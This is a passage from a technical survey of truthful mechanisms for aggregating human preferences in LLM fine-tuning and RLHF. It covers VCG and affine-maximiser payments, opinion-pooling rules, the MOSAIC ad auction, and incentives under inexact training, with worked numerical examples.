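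Finding the best pooled opinion is also easy if $d(P_i,p)$ is convex in $p$, meaning that the loss at a mixture of two pooled opinions is never more than the same mixture of their losses. A sum of convex functions is convex, and any mixture of two opinions is itself an opinion, so any local minimum of the total distance is also a global minimum. A developer can therefore use gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the total distance, and wherever it settles will be the best pooled opinion. To find what each labeler owes, she runs the calculation once with everyone's reports and once more for each labeler with that labeler's reports left out.

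Squared gaps are a convex loss, but some plausible losses are not convex. Suppose a labeler stops caring once the pooled opinion is more than 0.2 from hers, so her squared loss is capped at 0.04. If three such labelers report 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the best pooled opinion is 0.1. But a search that starts near 0.9 settles at 0.9, because a small step away from it raises the third labeler's loss and doesn't change the other two labelers' losses.

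Theorem 5.1 still holds for losses like these, provided the developer finds the true minimum. In practice she stops slightly short of it, even when the loss is convex, but this gives labelers little to gain by lying. If the total distance is always within 0.001 of its minimum, a labeler can gain at most 0.001 by lying.

### What happens with a larger panel

With squared gaps, one formula gives the cost for any number of labelers. Let $N$ be the size of the panel, $r$ labeler $i$'s report, and $\mu$ the average of the others' reports. The average of all $N$ reports is

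$$\hat p=\mu+\frac{r-\mu}{N},$$

so her report moves the result by $(r-\mu)/N$ away from where the others would have put it. Moving a pooled opinion a distance $s$ away from a group's average adds $s^2$ per member to the group's total squared gap, because the members' deviations from their own average cancel out. There are $N-1$ others, which gives

$$c_i=(N-1)\Big(\frac{r-\mu}{N}\Big)^2.$$

A labeler's payment does not depend on how spread out the other labelers' reports are. She pays the same whether they all report 0.5 or half report 0.9 and half report 0.1.

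For large panels, the cost is roughly $(r-\mu)^2/N$. It gets smaller as the panel grows, but so does the temptation. Suppose her true opinion is $t$ and she overstates it by $\delta$, so that $r=t+\delta$. The lie reduces her loss by

$$\frac{2(N-1)(t-\mu)\delta-\delta^2}{N^2}$$

and raises her cost by

$$\frac{2(N-1)(t-\mu)\delta+(N-1)\delta^2}{N^2}.$$

The terms containing $t-\mu$ are the same in both and cancel, so lying leaves her worse off by $\delta^2/N$. The table shows the figures for a labeler who holds 0.6 and reports 1.0 when the others average 0.2.

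| Panel size | Reduction in her loss | Increase in her cost | Net penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0533 | 0.1067 | 0.0533 |
| 10 | 0.0272 | 0.0432 | 0.0160 |
| 100 | 0.00315 | 0.00475 | 0.00160 |
| 1,000 | 0.000320 | 0.000480 | 0.000160 |

Truthful reporting is still best at every panel size, but only by a small margin in a large panel. A labeler who gets a little satisfaction from making a point, or who saves a little effort by always choosing an extreme, could easily ignore a penalty of 0.00016.

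One such labeler does little harm, since the penalty also equals the welfare the whole panel loses from her lie. But many together can do much more. If all 1,000 labelers overstate their support for answer 1 by 0.1, the pooled opinion shifts by 0.1 and total welfare falls by 10. Yet each labeler would save only 0.00001 by reporting truthfully.

The total the developer collects doesn't shrink in the same way. If everyone is honest, each labeler pays her squared gap from the panel's average, divided by $N-1$. These charges add up to the sample variance of the opinions, a standard measure of how much they differ. The total is 0.053 for the panel of three and would be 0.036 for a panel of 3,000 with the same mix of opinions, so recruiting more labelers mostly divides a similar sum among more people.

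### The family of pooling rules

Averaging is one choice among many. Park and colleagues use a family of pooling rules with a parameter $\alpha$. The pooled probability of answer $a$ is

$$\text{Agg-p}_\alpha(P)(a)=\frac{\big(\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}\big(\sum_i P_i(a')^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

The numerator combines the labelers' probabilities for one answer, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer does well at very high $\alpha$ if any single labeler strongly favours it, while at very low $\alpha$ its score depends on the labeler who likes it least. When $\alpha$ is zero or below, an answer's combined probability is zero if any labeler gives it zero probability.

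The formula doesn't work at $\alpha=0$ or at the two infinite ends, so the rules there are limits. For the panel of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the family gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | How the rule combines probabilities | Pooled probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | Minimum | 0.333 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.300 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.312 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.333 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 0.356 |
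| $+\infty$ | Maximum | 0.429 |

Theorem 5.2 connects this family to the charges. For each finite $\alpha$, it gives a distance whose total is smallest at the opinion that the rule picks, so Theorem 5.1 applies and provides a matching cost. When $\alpha$ is neither 0 nor 1, the distance is a variant of the Rényi divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

$$d_\alpha(P,p)=\frac{\operatorname{sgn}(\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\Big(1-\sum_a P(a)^\alpha\,p(a)^{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

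Here $\operatorname{sgn}(\alpha)$ is 1 for positive $\alpha$ and −1 for negative $\alpha$, which keeps the distance from going below zero.

To see why the theorem holds for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $S_a=\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha$. Minimising the total distance then means maximising $\sum_a S_a\,p(a)^{1-\alpha}$. At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't increase this sum, so $S_a\,p(a)^{-\alpha}$ must be the same for every answer. This makes $p(a)$ proportional to $S_a^{1/\alpha}$, which is the pooling formula. The same steps work for other values of $\alpha$. The distance is convex in $p$ for all of them, so these rules are also easy to compute.

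### The order of the arguments at zero

The case $\alpha=0$ needs a correction. For it, Park and colleagues take $d$ to be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{p(a)},$$

which generally changes if $P$ and $p$ swap places. With the report first, the part of the total that depends on the pooled opinion is $-\sum_a\big(\sum_i P_i(a)\big)\ln p(a)$. This is smallest when $p(a)$ is proportional to $\sum_i P_i(a)$, so the pooled opinion is the arithmetic mean. But that is the rule for $\alpha=1$, and Park and colleagues themselves note that $d_\alpha(P,p)$ approaches this divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

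With the pooled opinion first, the total becomes

$$\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_i)=N\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{g(a)},$$

where $g(a)$ is the geometric mean of the labelers' probabilities for answer $a$. This is smallest when $p(a)$ is proportional to $g(a)$, as the rule for $\alpha=0$ requires. The theorem's zero case is therefore correct only with the order reversed. The reversed version also follows from the rest of the family, because $d_\alpha(P,p)$ divided by $|\alpha|$ approaches $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P)$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

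A developer who overlooked this would lose the guarantee. Suppose the developer pools by the geometric mean but measures losses and externality costs with the report first, and labelers' true losses also follow that order. In the panel of three, honest reports give a pooled opinion of 0.312, but the sum of labeler 1's loss and cost is smallest when the pooled opinion is 0.333. Labeler 1 can produce that opinion by reporting 0.667 instead of 0.6. She gains only about 0.003, but truth is no longer a dominant strategy.

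### Choosing a rule also means choosing a loss

The charges in Theorem 5.2 make a rule truthful only if $d_\alpha$ is what labelers actually lose, so a developer can't choose freely from the family and rely on charges to make the rule truthful. If labelers' loss is the squared gap and the developer pools by the geometric mean, the rule is wrong for these labelers, and charging them according to a different distance doesn't fix it.

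The minimum rule shows how demanding this can be. The theorem has no distance for it because the rule is a limit of the family, and $d_\alpha$ can grow without bound as $\alpha$ falls. A developer could get close by using $\alpha=-20$, which pools the panel of three to 0.326, close to the 0.333 that both the minimum rule and the average give. Under $\alpha=1$, labeler 1 loses 0.15 and pays 0.09. Under $\alpha=-20$, she loses about 1,100 and pays about 530. The units are arbitrary, so the developer could rescale them, but the ratios between losses matter too. Under $\alpha=1$, labeler 1's loss is about 3.4 times the average loss of the other two labelers, and changing the pooled opinion would change these losses at very different rates under the two distances.

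For example, moving the pooled opinion from 0.3 to 0.4 multiplies labeler 2's loss by 3.6 under $\alpha=1$ and by about 420 under $\alpha=-20$. Few people with an opinion of 0.2 are likely to feel the change that sharply.

Park and colleagues extend the mechanism to rewards using the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers. They prove that pooling the labelers' reward scores and pooling their opinions can lead to the same result, assuming the rewards share a common lower bound. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because the formula depends only on differences between scores, so many sets of scores fit the same opinion.

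Two labelers have opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). With $\alpha=1$, the reward version averages the exponentials of their scores. If each score is the logarithm of a probability, the result is (0.4, 0.6), the average opinion. If each labeler's scores are instead shifted so that the lowest is zero, the exponentials are (1.5, 1) and (1, 4), and the result after normalizing is (1/3, 2/3). The result equals the average opinion if every labeler's exponentials add up to the same total.

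### From the pooled opinion to the trained model

Park and colleagues use the pooled opinion in a version of direct preference optimization for questions with two candidate answers. For each question, the developer pools the reports and draws one answer at random according to the pooled probabilities. She then updates the model as usual, treating the drawn answer as preferred and the other as rejected.

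The labelers' utility in the theorem depends on the pooled opinion, but users see only the model's answers, whose probabilities can differ greatly from that opinion. In direct preference optimization, the setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the model stays near its starting point. If training runs to completion, the model's odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 are its starting odds times the pooled odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the starting model favours neither answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. A pooled opinion of 1/3 for answer 1 means odds of 1 to 2, which training turns into 1 to 1,024. The model then almost never gives answer 1, even though the panel wanted it to have a third of the probability.

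This can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose labeler 1 wants the model itself to give answer 1 with probability 0.6, and her loss is the squared difference between 0.6 and the model's actual probability. If she is honest, her loss is 0.359 and her cost is 0.036, for a total of 0.394. If she reports 1.0, the pooled opinion rises to 0.467 and the model gives answer 1 about 21% of the time. Her loss falls to 0.153 and her cost rises to 0.142, so her total falls to 0.296. With $\beta=1$ the incentive to lie disappears in this example, because the trained model's probabilities then match the pooled opinion.

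Kleine Buening and colleagues raise a similar objection to a different scheme, which assumes labelers care about the estimated rewards. They argue it is more realistic to assume people care about what the trained model does.

### Who could impose the cost, and what the experiments tested

Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems don't charge labelers, but they consider charging them reasonable and possible, especially where everyone has to share a single reward model. They suggest that a government agency might one day regulate large models for the social good despite people's differing preferences, and that it could impose the charges as taxes. They also suggest that a large company such as OpenAI could adjust what it pays each labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who designed a method without payments, respond to this line of work that financial incentives are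 often impractical.

Park and colleagues' experiments don't test the charges. Both use two language models, GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B, and existing data on summaries of Reddit posts. In one, they fitted reward models that allowed for differences between workers, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five workers who had labelled the most. The best of these models predicted the workers' choices more accurately than a single shared reward model. In the other, they trained separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, combined them using five values of $\alpha$, and gave examples of the resulting summaries. This combines three standards of quality rather than the opinions of people who disagree.

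No labeler in either experiment faced a charge, so the support for the mechanism is mathematical. Its strength depends on how closely the assumed distance matches what labelers really want.

Later research relaxes parts of the design. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies payments for a provider that trains one language model on several participants' preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) also allows infinitely many outcomes, but doesn't ask people for numbers. Its main application is a local electricity market, where households would struggle to put an exact price on running the laundry later. Each household chooses between pairs of options, and the planner estimates the household's costs from those choices before calculating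 the payments. The paper points out that people are often better at comparing two options than at giving each a number. This is also a reason to doubt that labelers could report a probabilistic opinion as precise as 0.6.

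## Charging groups that share one fine-tuned model

A developer can ask a hospital or a company department to submit a reward model trained on its staff's judgements, instead of asking individuals for precise numbers. Sun and colleagues study a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several such groups, for example hospitals in the same city with different specialities. The groups have the same core values but somewhat different priorities. Training a separate model for each would often be inefficient, so they share one model and its cost. Each group can then gain by reporting a more extreme preference than it holds.

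### The groups and the provider's objective

Each group $i$ reports its number of members $w_i$ and a reward model $r_i$, which gives each possible output $x$ for a given prompt a value of zero or more. The provider rescales every reward model so that its highest value is 1, which stops a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its values by ten. Most of the results also hold if the values must instead add up to 1. A group can still claim more members than it has, up to a publicly known limit.

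Write $m(x)$ for the probability that a model $m$ gives output $x$. A member's valuation of the model is the average reward of its outputs, $v_i(m)=\sum_x m(x)\,r_i(x)$, and the group's valuation is $w_i$ times that. The provider chooses the model that maximises

$$A(m)=\sum_i w_i v_i(m)-D(m\,\|\,m_0),$$

where the divergence $D$ measures how far the model has moved from the initial model $m_0$. Sun and colleagues allow a whole family of divergences, including the KL divergence multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. With that choice, the best model has a simple form:

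$$m(x)\;\propto\; m_0(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\Big).$$

Suppose two hospitals share a model that can answer a question briefly or at length. The initial model is equally likely to do either, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each hospital has two doctors. Hospital 1's doctors value a brief answer at 1 and a long one at 0.5, and Hospital 2's doctors have the opposite values. If both hospitals report honestly, their preferences cancel out and fine-tuning doesn't change the model.

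### Lies that pay when nobody is charged

If Hospital 1 instead reports a value of 0 for long answers, the trained model answers briefly 73% of the time. Hospital 1's valuation rises from 1.5 to 1.73.

Theorem 4.2 in Sun and colleagues' paper shows that, without payments, a group can nearly always raise its average reward by marking down the output it likes least. This holds when the group values every output above zero and at least two outputs differently, and when every output keeps some probability after training. Marking down the least-liked output makes it less probable and makes all the others, which the group likes at least as much, more probable.

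If the values must add up to 1, a group that lowers the value for its least-liked output has to add that amount elsewhere, and it adds it to its favourite. The favourite then gains probability and the least-liked output loses some. The remaining outputs either all gain probability or all lose it. Any probability they gain comes from the least-liked output, and any they lose goes to the favourite, so the group is better off in both cases.

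A hospital does better by marking down its least-liked output than by reporting truthfully, whatever the other groups report. Unlike the labeler who exploited the minimum rule, it doesn't need to know what the others will report.

A group that already gives its least-liked output a value of zero can't mark it down any further. For this case, Theorem 4.3 looks at the outputs in between, assuming the divergence is smooth and strongly curved. It uses a formula for how the group's valuation responds to a small change in the value it reports for one output. With the KL divergence, the formula reduces to

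$$\frac{r_i(x)-v_i(m)}{\lambda}.$$

The group gains by overstating its value for an output that it likes more than the model's average answer, and by understating its value for one that it likes less. Suppose a group with one member values three outputs at 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\lambda$ is 1. If honest reports would give these outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the group's average reward is 0.75. The middle output is worth less than that to the group, so reporting 0 for it raises the average to 0.78. If honest reports would instead give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is only 0.25, and the group can raise it to 0.29 by reporting 1 for the middle output. To choose the right lie, the group needs some idea of how likely the fine-tuned model will be to produce each output.

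The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a group to benefit from lying, and Sun and colleagues argue that this condition is very likely to hold. One exception is a group that gives every output a value of either 0 or 1. It has no more extreme values to report, so it can only exaggerate its size.

### A charge that includes the divergence

The ordinary VCG payment would charge Hospital 1 for the harm its report causes Hospital 2. That payment doesn't work here because the provider cares about the divergence as well as the hospitals' valuations.

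Suppose Hospital 1 has four doctors instead of two, so that honest reports lead to brief answers 73% of the time. If Hospital 1 pays only for Hospital 2's loss, its utility rises and falls with the two hospitals' total valuation, which is highest when every answer is brief. The provider doesn't make every answer brief because of the divergence. Hospital 1 can therefore gain 0.22 after paying the charge by reporting a value of 0 for long answers, which raises the share of brief answers to 95%.

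The remedy is to count the divergence as part of what the group affects. Let $A_{-i}(m)=A(m)-w_iv_i(m)$ be the provider's objective without group $i$'s valuation, and let $m^*$ be the model the provider chooses. Group $i$ pays

$$c_i=\max_m A_{-i}(m)-A_{-i}(m^*).$$

Economists call a rule an affine maximiser if it chooses the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the participants' valuations plus a fixed term for each outcome. The payment here is the one that matches such a rule, and the fixed term is the negative of the divergence. This term plays the same role as the government that Nisan adds to a public project as an extra participant with a known valuation.

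The table returns to the case where Hospital 1 has two doctors.

| Hospital 1's report | Share of brief answers | Its valuation | Its payment | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doctors, no preference | 0.269 | 1.269 | 0 | 1.269 |
| 2 doctors, long answers worth 0.5 (truth) | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.120 | 1.380 |
| 2 doctors, long answers worth 0 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.462 | 1.269 |
| 4 doctors, long answers worth 0.5 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.462 | 1.269 |

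Without Hospital 1, the model would answer briefly 27% of the time. Hospital 1's honest report raises this to 50%, which leaves Hospital 2 worse off by 0.231. But it also returns the model to its starting point, which reduces the divergence by 0.111. Hospital 1 pays the difference, 0.120.

The VCG proof carries over with one change. The group's utility is

$$w_iv_i(m^*)+A_{-i}(m^*)-\max_m A_{-i}(m).$$

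As before, the group can't affect the last term. The rest is the provider's objective calculated with the group's true reward model and true size, so the provider maximises it when the group reports honestly. The proof covers lies about values, size or both. The last two rows of the table are the same because both lies lead to the same model, and a group's report affects its payment only through the model.

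This is Proposition 4.4, which also shows that payments are never negative and that an honest group never ends up with negative utility. The utility guarantee compares taking part with having no model at all, so an honest group can still be worse off than if it had kept the initial model and skipped the project. In the example, this happens to both hospitals, which end up with the initial model and each pay 0.12 for it.

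### Objectives that don't add up across groups

Some training rules are designed for fairness rather than the highest total valuation. Nash social welfare multiplies the groups' valuations together, so one group's very low valuation makes the product low. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model for whichever group is worst off. Neither objective is a group's own valuation plus a remainder, so the provider can't use the payment above to make the group's utility match the objective.

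Another payment might still work. The general test is cycle monotonicity, which Jean-Charles Rochet introduced in 1987. Call a reward model together with a group size a type. Let $\ell(s,t)$ be the valuation that a group of true type $t$ gains by reporting $t$ instead of $s$, before payments, with the other groups' reports held fixed. Honesty is best only if this gain covers any extra charge:

$$\ell(s,t)\ge c(t)-c(s).$$

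If we add up these inequalities along any sequence of types that ends where it began, the payments cancel, so the gains around the loop must total at least zero. Rochet proved the converse, that if every loop's total is at least zero, some payment makes the rule truthful. To construct it, the provider picks a starting type and charges each type $t$ the smallest total of $\ell$ along any chain of types from the starting type to $t$.

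A rule that helps the worst-off group can fail this test if group sizes are private. Consider an example that ignores the divergence, in which Group 2's members value only long answers. The rule maximises the average reward per member of the worst-off group, so group sizes don't affect its choice. If Group 1 is a single doctor who values only brief answers, the rule picks brief answers half the time. If Group 1 is four doctors who value brief answers at 1 and long ones at 0.5, the rule picks brief answers only a third of the time, because these doctors also get some value from long ones.

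Raising the share of brief answers from a third to a half is worth 1/6 to the single doctor and 1/3 to the four doctors together. The provider must charge at least 1/3 more for the higher share to stop the four from posing as the single doctor, but at most 1/6 more to stop the single doctor from posing as the four, so no payment can prevent both.

Checking every loop is hard for a realistic training rule, and Sun and colleagues leave the search for a simpler condition to future work. Rules that maximise the sum of valuations minus a divergence always satisfy the loop condition, because a payment that makes truthful reporting optimal under them already exists.

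### How little the provider can change the bill

A training rule has payment equivalence if any two payment rules that make it truthful differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. When everyone knows the group sizes and only the reward models are private, payment equivalence follows from the classical uniqueness theorem, because any reward model can change gradually into any other.

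When group sizes are private, the possible types fall into separate pieces, because sizes are whole numbers and a group of three can't gradually become a group of four. Other payments might therefore also make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, as they did for the labeler whose value for a style could only be 3 or 5.

Theorem 4.9 connects types of different group sizes through a group with no preference. If a group values every output equally, its report doesn't affect the trained model, however many members it has. Three indifferent members therefore lead to the same model as four, and a truthful mechanism must charge both groups the same, because otherwise the group would report whichever size was cheaper. One can then change any type gradually into an indifferent one, switch its size, and change it gradually into any other type.

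The argument also requires a continuous training rule, one where a small change in the groups' combined rewards changes the model's probabilities only slightly. Sun and colleagues prove that rules using the KL divergence or the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared differences, are continuous. Every truthful payment for these rules is therefore the affine-maximiser payment plus a surcharge that may depend on the other groups' reports and the initial model.

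Theorem 4.11 limits the surcharge further. An indifferent group pays nothing under the affine-maximiser rule, so the surcharge can't be negative unless the provider is willing to pay some groups. If honest groups must never end up with negative utility, the surcharge must also be almost zero in some cases. Sun and colleagues construct a case in which group $i$ values a single output that the initial model almost never gives, while every other group wants the opposite. Group $i$ gets so little value from the trained model that all but a tiny surcharge would make its utility negative.

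In other cases the provider can charge more. Given Hospital 2's report in the example, the provider could add up to 0.38 to Hospital 1's bill. The limit is 0.38 because the type that would gain least, a single doctor who values only brief answers, would have a utility of 0.38 before the surcharge.

The payments depend on how much each group pulls the model away from what the others and the provider want, not on how much computing the project used, so they are an awkward way to share the cost of training. A large group with no preference would get the model for free unless the provider added a surcharge.

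### What the Llama-2 experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. In a game they call "Harmless vs. Humor", one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. For this game, they first fine-tuned the model on conversations with an assistant. In "Faithful vs. Summary", the model summarised Reddit posts. One group cared about faithfulness to the post, and the other about the general quality of the summary. They used an existing reward model to represent each group's preferences. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

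To save computing, the experiment considered only blends of two models, each trained on one of the two rewards. Each blend averaged the two models' parameters in a different proportion. The provider picked the blend with the highest reported welfare after subtracting the KL penalty.

The experiments tested two kinds of lie. In one, a group reported $\alpha$ times its true size. In the other, it reported $\beta$ times its own reward model plus $(1-\beta)$ times the other group's. When $\beta$ is above 1, this report subtracts part of the other group's reward model, so the liar has to know that group's preferences. Both lies raised the lying group's valuation but also its payment, and honest reporting gave the highest utility in every setting.

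Some smaller simulations used three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In one, the true sizes were 4, 5 and 3, and the helpfulness group lied about its size:

| Size claimed | Its valuation | Its utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (truth) | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming 6 members makes no difference, presumably because the provider still picks the same model from its short list. Claiming 12 nearly quadruples the group's valuation, so without a charge the group would have a strong incentive to lie.

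Sun and colleagues also ran a synthetic game with five groups and ten outputs, in which one group understated its value for its least-liked output and overstated its value for its favourite. For small lies, doubling the size of the lie roughly doubled the gain in valuation and quadrupled the loss in utility. A group that exaggerates slightly therefore loses very little, like a labeler in a large panel.

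These experiments provide little independent support for the mechanism. The proof already guarantees that honesty is best when the provider picks exactly the best model from a fixed list, so any other result would have meant a calculation error. The more informative finding is that simple lies can shift the choice among real language models enough to benefit the liar. No person or organisation chose what to report, and the main experiment covered only two groups and two simple ways of lying.

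The proof also requires a list of blends that doesn't depend on what groups report. A real provider would probably have to use the reported reward models to train the models it blends, so a group could change the list by lying. Computing the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that take less computation, and they bound how much a group could gain by lying when the reward models contain errors.

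### Auctioning influence over a chatbot's reply

Fine-tuning is impractical if the participants change with every question, as they might if advertisers competed to influence a chatbot's replies. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction for this setting that leaves the language model unchanged and doesn't need access to its parameters.

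The objective has the same form as before. The platform aims to maximize the advertisers' total expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a reference model's replies. The user doesn't bid, so her interests count only through the KL penalty.

The ideal probabilities follow the same formula as the hospitals' model, but nobody can evaluate it for every possible reply. MOSAIC uses a sample instead:

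1. The platform generates a set of candidate replies $y_1,\dots,y_M$.
2. Each advertiser reports a value $r_i(y_j)$ for each candidate.
3. The platform gives each candidate a weight $q_j$ proportional to its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.
4. It draws the final reply, choosing candidate $j$ with probability $p_j$ proportional to $q_j\exp\big(\sum_i r_i(y_j)/\lambda\big)$.

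The weights come from importance sampling, a standard technique. If the generating model produces a reply ten times as often as the reference model would, that reply's weight is divided by ten. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches that of the best possible fine-tuning.

With a limited sample, though, the result is usually not the best over all possible replies, so the platform can't rely on a VCG payment that assumes it is. Soumalias and colleagues use Rochet payments instead, which start from the utility that an honest advertiser should end up with:

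$$U_i(r_i)=\lambda\log\sum_j q_j\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_i(y_j)+R_{-i}(y_j)}{\lambda}\Big)-C_i.$$

Here $R_{-i}(y_j)$ is the total value that the other advertisers report for candidate $j$, and $C_i$ can be any amount that doesn't depend on advertiser $i$'s report. The advertiser pays its reported expected value minus $U_i$.

This function has two useful properties. It is convex, and if the advertiser raises its value for candidate $j$ slightly, $U_i$ rises at a rate of $p_j$, the probability of that candidate. Suppose the advertiser's true values are $r$ but it reports $s$. Its utility is then

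$$U_i(s)+\sum_j p_j(s)\big(r(y_j)-s(y_j)\big).$$

This is the height, at $r$, of the line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) tangent to $U_i$ at $s$. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the advertiser's utility is at most $U_i(r)$, which it gets by telling the truth. The argument works for any set of candidates, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy however few there are. It assumes that the advertiser cares about its average result over the final random draw, and that the platform generates the candidates without using the advertisers' reports.

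Once the candidates are fixed, the procedure behind Rochet payments exactly maximises the same kind of objective as the affine maximiser, with the weights $q_j$ (scaled to add up to 1) as the starting probabilities. If $C_i$ is set to the value of the logarithmic term without advertiser $i$, the two payments are the same. Each advertiser's utility then equals what it adds to the objective, which fits Soumalias and colleagues' aim of tying utility to an advertiser's contribution to social welfare. With one brief and one long candidate and the two hospitals as bidders, Hospital 1 would again pay 0.120 and have a utility of 1.380.

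A larger sample therefore improves the replies but isn't needed for honesty. If one reply in a hundred mentions an advertiser's product, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none that do, and the advertiser can't change that by reporting honestly. The platform can improve the odds by giving the generating model information about the advertisers. But if the advertisers wrote that information themselves, they could influence the candidate replies by misdescribing their products, and the proof doesn't cover this.

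*LLM-Auction* (2025) compares another advertising system with MOSAIC, but replaces MOSAIC's payments with first-price ones, where the winner pays its own bid. The comparison therefore tests how well MOSAIC picks replies, but not its payments. Unlike the standard theory, *LLM-Auction* treats first-price bidding as truthful, but only under its own model of how advertisers behave.

Reporting a value for every candidate reply is also a lot of work. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) instead has each advertiser submit a single number for each segment of the reply, such as a sentence or paragraph, and runs a separate auction for each segment. Its definition of DSIC applies to one segment at a time. But the model writes each segment based on the earlier ones, so an advertiser might still gain by overbidding early to influence the rest of the reply.

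## What survives when preferences are estimated and training is inexact

VCG's guarantee that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy depends on two conditions that RLHF rarely meets. The developer must have each participant's reported value for every outcome, but labelers usually only choose between pairs of answers. The developer must also pick the outcome with the highest total reported value, but training stops at a good model rather than the best one.

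When preferences are estimated or training is inexact, a developer can usually achieve at most approximate DSIC, meaning that no one can gain more than a stated amount by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based method, which uses no payments, is also only approximately strategyproof, and Rawat describes it as trading off truthfulness against the quality of the final model.

### When training misses the best outcome

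Suppose a developer is choosing between brief, medium and long answers. Training starts with brief answers and moves to the next length as long as reported welfare rises, so it can stop too early.

| | Brief | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true value | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Others' reported total | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If labeler 1 is honest, training stops at brief, because medium has a lower sum. The others get 2 when they could have had 3, so she pays 1 and nets 1. If she claims that medium is worth 2 to her, its sum rises to 5, and training moves to medium and then to long. The others now get 3, so she pays nothing and nets 4.

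*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) explains that even when the algorithm that picks the outcome is a poor one, VCG payments still make a labeler's utility rise and fall with the sum of her true valuation and the others' reported valuations. Her only reason to lie is therefore to push the algorithm toward an outcome with a higher sum, so a lie that helps her also makes the others better off.

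A developer can't count on such lies being helpful, because labelers don't know what the others will report. Suppose the others' totals are 3, 4 and 0. If labeler 1 is honest, she now gets brief answers and a utility of 1, while the same lie leaves training stuck at medium and gets her 0. No report is best in both cases. Training reaches long in the first case only if the value she reports for medium is less than 1 below the value she reports for brief, but it stays at brief in the second only if the gap is at least 1.

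Nisan and Ronen give an example in which an auctioneer sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values it at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice would do better to bid \$1.5 million, because she would then come second and win the item for \$1 million. But then Bob would want to bid below her, and even Carol could end up winning.

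In the example with three lengths, training on honest reports fell 3 short of the best sum, and the labeler who lied gained exactly 3. As with pooled opinions, no labeler can gain more than $\eta$ by lying, where $\eta$ is the most by which training can fall short of the highest reported welfare. But a developer who doesn't know how good the best possible model is can't easily tell how large $\eta$ is. It may also be larger than the penalty for lying. In the panel of 1,000 labelers who reported opinions, exaggerating by 0.4 lowered a labeler's payoff by only 0.00016, so the gain from a training shortfall of 0.001 could easily exceed that loss.

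### Exact search over a restricted set

One remedy is to consider fewer outcomes but always find the best of them. Nisan and Ronen call a rule maximal in its range if it always picks the best of the outcomes it can produce. VCG payments make such a rule truthful, because the ordinary proof applies with the range as the set of outcomes. The developer in the example could decide in advance to consider only brief and long answers and compare the two directly. She would then choose long in the first case and brief in the second, and labeler 1 would have no reason to lie.

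The drawback is that nobody can get medium answers, even if everyone wants them. Nisan and Ronen give the example of an auctioneer who sells many items as one bundle to whoever values the bundle most. With five bidders, this achieves at least a fifth of the highest possible welfare. This is because in the best division of the items, at least one bidder gets a fifth or more of the total value, and that bidder values the whole bundle at least as much as their share.

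For auctions of several items, Nisan and Ronen also proved a near-converse. If VCG payments make truth a dominant strategy, the algorithm must be maximal in its range, except possibly in rare cases where two allocations tie. If the algorithm also falls short of the best allocation overall, it must sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it. The near-converse extends to affine maximisers, the family that includes Sun and colleagues' payments. Nisan and Ronen left open whether their theorem holds when valuations are bounded or the algorithm is random. Both are normal in RLHF, so the theorem gives reason for concern about language models but doesn't prove that the same problem arises there.

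Their other remedy keeps the imperfect algorithm but lets each person appeal by submitting, along with her valuation, a program that suggests different inputs for the algorithm. The developer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the inputs from each appeal, then keeps the result with the highest welfare according to the original reports.

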